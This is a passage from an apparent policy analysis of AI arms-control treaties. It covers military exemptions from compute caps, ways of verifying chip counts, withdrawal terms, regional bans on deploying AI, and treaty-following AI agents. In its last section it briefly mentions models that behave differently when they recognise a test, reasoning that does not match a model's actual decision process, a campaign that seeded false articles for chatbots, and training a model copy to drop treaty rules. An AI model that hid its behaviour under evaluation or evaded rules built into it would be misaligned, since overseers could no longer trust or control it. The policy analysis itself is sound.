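A third option is to let a military site run models but not train them. With the methods of 2025, training models requires much faster connections between chips than running them does. Inspectors could therefore have slow cables installed and check them periodically, without reading anything on the computers. But developers might learn to train over slow connections. The draft bans research into some methods for doing so, but a secret laboratory could do that research without many chips.

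The simplest exemption would let each state keep a few sealed sites with a fixed number of chips, without having to disclose what the chips were doing. On the assumptions in the table, about 80 chips running continuously would take a year to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty could therefore allow one or two sites of that size without giving armed forces a quick way past the cap. Each site could still exceed the limit on further training of existing models in about five weeks, so the states would have to accept that or allow fewer chips. They would also have to stop sites from pooling their chips, since ten sites of 80 chips could together reach the cap in 36 days.

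A fixed limit on chips also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. If they keep improving at the historical rate, in three years 80 chips could do in two weeks what now takes them a year. The parties would have to lower the limit regularly or enforce the research ban inside the sealed sites too. The second option is harder, because the draft relies on interviewing researchers and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. A defence ministry would probably rather give up chips than let a rival question its scientists.

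### Checking a secret site

The least revealing monitoring method is to count chips before they reach the site. Most advanced AI chips come from a few factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a sealed building. They could then watch the exits, as American inspectors did at a Soviet missile factory, without seeing what was inside.

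This would work better for new chips than for old ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure matches the largest cluster in the table. Intelligence agencies would have to find unregistered clusters in other ways. According to the same draft, they could probably locate sites with around 10,000 chips from their size, heat and power supply, but might or might not detect sites with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is therefore the most awkward case, because it might escape notice and could still exceed the cap in a month.

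Measuring electricity is also fairly discreet, because a meter outside the fence shows whether the chips are busy but not what they are computing. A sudden rise in activity at an intelligence centre might still warn an enemy of an operation, so the site could report weekly totals instead of live readings. Electricity use alone cannot reliably distinguish a training run from heavy ordinary use, so inspectors would probably combine metering with limits on the connections between chips.

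Devices on the chips might eventually do better. They could record what kind of work a chip had done, or stop it from doing banned work, and report nothing else. Current chips are not secure enough for this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Armed forces would also worry that a device meant to let a rival check their chips might let the rival spy on them or switch the chips off.

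The most informative verification methods are the least suited to secret sites. The draft would let inspectors ask operators to declare each job their chips have done and then rerun some of those jobs to check the answers. A weapons laboratory would have to hand over its secret calculations to comply. If no method gives enough assurance, the draft requires the chips to be switched off, which inspectors can verify without learning any secrets.

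Surprise inspections would be less useful than they are for chemical weapons. The draft gives a government 24 hours to admit inspectors, much less time than the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A government could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in that time, but it could easily stop a training run and delete its files. Without tamper-proof records from before the visit, inspectors would find the computers but no evidence of the training run.

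Together, these methods could verify a limit on the number of chips at a secret site, and perhaps a ban on training there. They could not yet verify that a large secret site was training only permitted models. A military exemption defined by size would therefore be far easier to check than one defined by purpose.

### Whether to exempt anything

The main argument for a military exemption is that the United States and China might not join without one. A treaty that covered only civilian training would still bind the companies that do most frontier development. It would slow competition between them and require fewer intrusive inspections. An open exemption is also better than secret cheating like the Soviet Union's on biological weapons.

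A second argument for a small exemption is that it would prevent some disputes over false alarms. If the treaty covered every military server with a few AI chips, inspectors would spend much of their time on computers that posed no danger, and each refusal to admit them would look like evidence of cheating, as Iraq's refusals did.

A general exemption for military training would defeat a cap meant to prevent dangerous capabilities. The two governments could continue the race in secret, with less public scrutiny than companies get now. Each would have to assume that the other was using its exemption fully. Other states would ask for the same right, as Russia did after Britain and the United States claimed an exemption for Diego Garcia.

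How much a government wants the exemption depends largely on what it believes about the risk. Leaders who expect a very capable model to win wars will want to keep the option of training one, but an exemption is worth little to leaders who expect the model to escape their own army's control. Scher and colleagues hope that fear of losing control will lead both governments to consent, but concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025. Experts also disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government could read that result as a reason for a treaty or as a sign that most experts think the danger is small.

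The case against exempting large training runs is stronger, at least for a treaty with this purpose, because one exempt cluster could undo the cap within days. Allowing small sealed sites is reasonable, since they would weaken the treaty little and give armed forces somewhere to work unobserved. Less intrusive inspections at larger sites are also worth offering, provided the cap still applies there.

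### Leaving the agreement

Governments consider how they could leave a treaty before they join it. If leaving is easy, a government risks less by joining, but it can also be less sure that its rival will stay.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues makes leaving very hard. A member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must remove its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could use sabotage or military force to stop it. A small state might feel bound by these terms, but the United States or China seems very unlikely to destroy its own data centres in order to leave. A government that foresaw being asked to do so might never sign.

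They also mention stronger devices that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These switches would make withdrawal much less attractive. But in a war, the enemy could use them to shut down any military computing centre that contained them, so armed forces would probably demand an exemption from the switches even if they accepted the cap.

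Finke would let states leave more easily. He considers a five-year agreement between China and the members of NATO. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose four months because no one had built a frontier data centre faster than that, so members could respond in time if an outsider began to catch up.

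There is little precedent for specifying when such a treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence and the environment, and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most include terms for a dissatisfied member to withdraw. A fixed term is easier to agree on, but he warns that companies could spend the last months preparing to resume training. Armed forces could do the same, for instance by building data centres they would not need until the treaty expired.

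The length of notice required for withdrawal matters more if military clusters are exempt. Suppose Corvia and Belmar have both accepted the cap, and Corvia begins a 145-day run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips at an exempt base. Belmar learns of the run on the first day and immediately gives notice of withdrawal. If the notice period is four months, Belmar is free to start its own large run about three weeks before Corvia finishes. If it is 12 months, Belmar can't start until more than seven months after Corvia finishes.

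Without the exemption, Corvia's run would be a material breach, and Belmar could invoke the Vienna Convention's rules to suspend the treaty between them, possibly without waiting. The exemption would take away Belmar's quickest lawful response, because a run that the treaty permits is not a breach.

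## Drafting limits on AI deployment, and regional bans

A training cap does not restrict models that already exist, so governments might also want to limit deployment. Deployment is much harder to confine to one place than training, because a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy, and running it takes far less computing power than training it.

Running an AI model can take far fewer chips than training it. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so one with 100 billion parameters would need about 5 × 10^14 operations to read a 2,000-token surveillance report and write a 500-token assessment. An army with one server of eight H100 chips could assess about 55,000 reports a day using only 4 per cent of the chips' capacity. Training the same model with 10^24 FLOP would occupy 1,000 such chips for about a month. The army would not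 have to declare its eight chips under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which sets its limit at 16.

The main proposals for verification don't cover a server this small. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, including military limits. "Large-scale" here means thousands of chips running for several months, which could include a chatbot with many millions of users but not the army's server.

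Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that monitoring deployment requires knowing about every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the model's files inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. This can't work for a model whose files are already public, and an army that expects to fight with damaged communications will want copies outside the data centre.

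### Where is a deployed model?

A regional ban has to define what counts as being inside the region. This is fairly easy for a nuclear bomb, which is in one place at a time. For a deployed model, drafters could go by the location of the servers, the operator or the effects, or by which state controls the system.

Suppose Halvia, the invented Pacific state, and its neighbours ban AI systems that choose or recommend people to attack. Belmar, an outside power that has not accepted the ban, runs such a system on servers at its base in Halvia. An officer in Belmar sends the model drone footage from Nerova, a country outside the region. The model recommends a target, the officer approves it, and a Belmar ship fires a missile that kills two people. No treaty or court appears to have applied these tests to an AI model, so the answers in the table are inferences from older rules.

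| Test | Where the system counts as being | Does the regional ban cover it? | How Belmar could avoid the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Halvia | Yes | Run a copy at home or on a ship |
| Operator | Belmar | No | Keep its officers out of the region |
| Effect | Nerova | No | Strike only outside the region |
| Control | Wherever Belmar uses it | Only if Belmar consents | Refuse to join |

The server test is closest to the nuclear treaties' ban on stationing. It gives Halvia a clear duty, because the machines are on its land. But Belmar could move the model to a data centre at home and still carry out the same strike. The extra distance would hardly matter, since a signal takes about a twentieth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre.

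The operator test would not cover this strike, but unlike the server test, it would cover a Halvian officer in Halvia who used Belmar's model over the internet on servers abroad. Members that want to restrain their own armies therefore need the operator test.

A test based on effect would protect people in the region, wherever the model ran. It resembles the no-use promise in the nuclear protocols and, like that promise, would bind Belmar only if Belmar consented.

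Belmar could not escape the control test by moving the model, because the duty would apply to Belmar itself. Belmar is plainly responsible for what its own officers do, but its responsibility is less clear if a company operates the model for it. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a state can be responsible for private conduct under its "effective control". On one expert reading, this includes conduct the state can order stopped. A treaty could avoid this dispute by making each party responsible for any AI system its forces use, whoever operates it.

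Drafters can combine tests. The most sensible combination is probably for members to ban the servers and operators on their own territory and ask outside powers for promises based on control and effect.

### The relay station at Ramstein

Germany's highest court has dismissed a partly similar case, which challenged the US use of Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. DW's *US drone war* (2025) reports that the United States can steer its Reaper drones through Ramstein. American forces built the satellite relay station there partly for armed drones, according to JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025).

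An American drone strike in Yemen in August 2012 killed two relatives of Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, who later asked German courts to make the German government act. In 2019 an appeal court partly agreed and ordered Germany to take appropriate measures to ensure that the United States used the Ramstein base for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law (German Practice in International Law, *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, 2021). The order did not require Germany to forbid the use of the base for drones. The Federal Administrative Court then ruled for the government.

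On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the men's complaint. It said Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, but only if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025) reports that the case did not meet these requirements. osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reports more narrowly that the court left open whether Germany was responsible, because the lower courts had found no serious danger of systematic violations. According to the official summary, reproduced by the law professors Frau and Brunner, judges must also give considerable weight to the government's reading of international law if that reading is defensible.

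Claimants from Nerova would probably have a better case against Halvia than the Ramstein claimants had against Germany. The servers in Halvia helped choose the target, whereas Ramstein passed on signals, so the connection to the host's territory is closer. They could also cite the regional ban without having to show that Belmar's strikes systematically broke the laws of war. But Halvia might argue that the model only summarised footage and did not "recommend" anyone. A court that followed the German approach would give weight to that argument if it was defensible.

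The German case also points to a gap in the ban. If Belmar ran the model at home and only relayed data through its base, Halvia would contain no banned server or operator. This would be the AI equivalent of transit. Halvia could hardly prohibit it without prohibiting the relay altogether, because encrypted targeting data looks much like other encrypted traffic.

### What members could ban without Belmar's consent

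Hosting, sale, procurement and local use take place within the members' jurisdiction. Halvia could forbid its data centres to rent servers for targeting, its companies to sell targeting systems and its army to buy or use them. Members could also pressure foreign suppliers. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on AI agents meeting certain standards. That might persuade a company that sells office software across the region, but not one whose main customer is Belmar's army.

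The ban would bind Belmar's forces only if Belmar accepted it through a protocol, as outside powers do for nuclear-weapon-free zones. Without that consent, Halvia would have to keep banned systems out of a base it might have no right to inspect. Halvia could still negotiate conditions when it renewed the lease, just as Australia required visiting B-52s to be unarmed.

Regional AI bans therefore resemble nuclear-weapon-free zones in the law on consent and the awkward position of the host, but much less in their effect on an outside power. A missile's location determines what it can hit, so keeping it out of a region can remove a military option. But Belmar can use a copy of its model at home for the same strikes. A ban on local servers would hinder Belmar little in peacetime, though it might matter in a war if an enemy cut cables or jammed satellites.

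Members could also abandon an AI ban more easily than a nuclear one, because even a small army could download a public model and adapt it. In this respect, the ban would be closer to the landmine convention.

A regional AI ban would thus mostly limit what its members did to one another. It could be worth having where governments fear their neighbours more than they fear an outside power.

### An American hub in the Philippines

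Foreign-owned data centres also raise the question of whose law applies inside them. In April 2026 the US State Department announced plans for a 4,000-acre industrial site on the Philippine island of Luzon, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026). It would be the first site in Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure supply chains for AI and computer chips.

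Beltran's *Can a US-governed 'Pax Silica' hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* recounts early reports that the site would operate under American common law. Philippine officials denied this in May. Joshua Bingcang, head of the state agency that redevelops former military bases, said that the United States had asked to put the project beyond local jurisdiction, "but we did not agree to that" (The Straits Times, *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub*, 2026). The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines* reports that the government also refused a request for diplomatic immunity at the site. These terms come from officials' statements, and a final agreement could differ.

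The hub is an industrial project, but the dispute over jurisdiction would matter just as much for a military cloud site. If the Philippines had accepted the American request and later joined a regional AI ban, it would have had to enforce the ban in a place where its own law did not fully apply. Mauritius has a similar problem on Diego Garcia. A host that keeps jurisdiction can license operators, demand records and send inspectors. The inspectors might not know what an encrypted model was doing, but they could at least follow up a tip from an employee.

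The Philippine constitution allows foreign military bases, troops or facilities only under a treaty that the Senate has approved. Newswav's *Legal and sovereignty questions*, a copy of a column in The Manila Times (2026), notes that the government may call Pax Silica purely economic and conclude it without a treaty. The column argues that whether this is correct depends on what the project actually involves.

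A regional ban that covered only military facilities would be difficult to apply to data centres. If a company rented a tenth of its servers to the US Navy, the building would still be commercial, but the navy could run a targeting model there. The ban would not cover this use, so drafters would do better to define hosting by who uses the computing power and for what.

### Limits on particular functions

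Drafters could instead limit what AI may do, wherever it is deployed. *Treaty-Following AI* shows that violations of such limits vary in how easily other states could detect them. If a treaty required regular technology transfers, the recipients would soon notice a missed one. The victim of a forbidden cyberattack would notice it, but might be unable to prove that an AI agent had carried it out, or for which state. If a government secretly used AI agents to automate AI research on its own networks, other states might not find out for a long time.

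Little seems to have been published on what outsiders could observe about compliance with the two military limits that governments discuss most, so these judgements are tentative. Human control over nuclear launch is probably among the hardest to check. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program would give the order to fire. Even an actual launch would not show which of them gave the order. The United States and China could explain their procedures or let each other watch an exercise, but either could change its software the next day.

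Attacks on people leave more evidence, such as wreckage, recorded signals and survivors' accounts. If a drone attacks a soldier after the defenders have jammed its radio link, it may have chosen the target itself, though an operator could have marked the soldier before losing contact. Engineers might learn more from the software of a captured drone. Such evidence would not help with Belmar's strike, because the remains of the missile would not show that a model had recommended the target. A treaty could require armed forces to record who approved each attack and on what advice, and to show the record to a neutral examiner after a disputed strike, but the attacker would write and keep that record.

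### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the limit into AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little further instruction. A treaty-following agent would normally obey its government but would refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. The proposal extends earlier work on agents that follow domestic law (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). The motive, explained in an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 3*, is that a state will hesitate to make an agreement if the other side cannot show that its agents will carry it out.

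Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would look for treaty provisions that doing so might breach. It would consider how each provision could reasonably apply and, if the text was unclear, consult other sources, such as the rulings of a tribunal the treaty set up. It would then estimate the risk of a breach. If the risk was higher than the treaty allowed, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a lawful alternative.

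Because AI agents can search long documents quickly, negotiators could write far more detailed treaties, with separate rules for individual military bases or data centres. This would partly solve the problem of location. If Belmar's model contained the rule against targeting people, so would an exact copy, and Belmar could not escape the rule by moving the model home. But Belmar could train a copy to ignore the rule.

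Such a treaty would need at least two parties, and it would do little unless they included the states whose agents worried the others. The parties would also have to decide which agents it covered. If it applied only to the defence ministry's agents, a government could give the forbidden task to another department's agents. The paper recommends making each state legally responsible for the agents it deploys, so that a government could not disown them after a breach.

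The paper acknowledges that current agents are not reliable enough. In an international student competition in 2025, judges gave legal arguments written by AI average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weak. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its decision, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably make current systems follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that doing the same with more capable systems may be extremely difficult.

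Treaty-following agents would reduce the need to supervise what each government told them to do. But other states would have to verify that a government was using the approved agents and not running unrestricted ones in a hidden data centre or through a private company. For military agents, this verification would bring back much of the trade-off between transparency and security, because checking which model runs on a secret network requires some access to that network.

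The paper does not settle whether armed forces would accept such agents. They have one good reason to accept them, because an agent willing to break a treaty whenever it expected its own side to benefit could start a crisis that no commander wanted. Their main worry would be that an enemy who knew the agent's rules could exploit them. The enemy might make a command post look like a hospital, for instance, so that the agent would refuse a lawful attack. It could also try to corrupt the agent's sources. The paper describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time.

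Commanders would therefore want an override, but if they could use it secretly, the other side could no longer be sure that the agents would follow the treaty. An override is hard to avoid anyway, because a state may lawfully suspend a treaty after a material breach. Somebody must then be able to tell the agents that the treaty no longer applies, and that person could also tell them this while it is still in force.

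Armed forces would probably accept treaty-following agents only for a few simple prohibitions that they already intended to observe, such as a ban on entering a rival's nuclear command networks. The treaty could require automatic notice to the other party whenever a commander overrides an agent, much as states must give notice before they withdraw from a treaty. But that notice would warn the enemy that an attack might follow.
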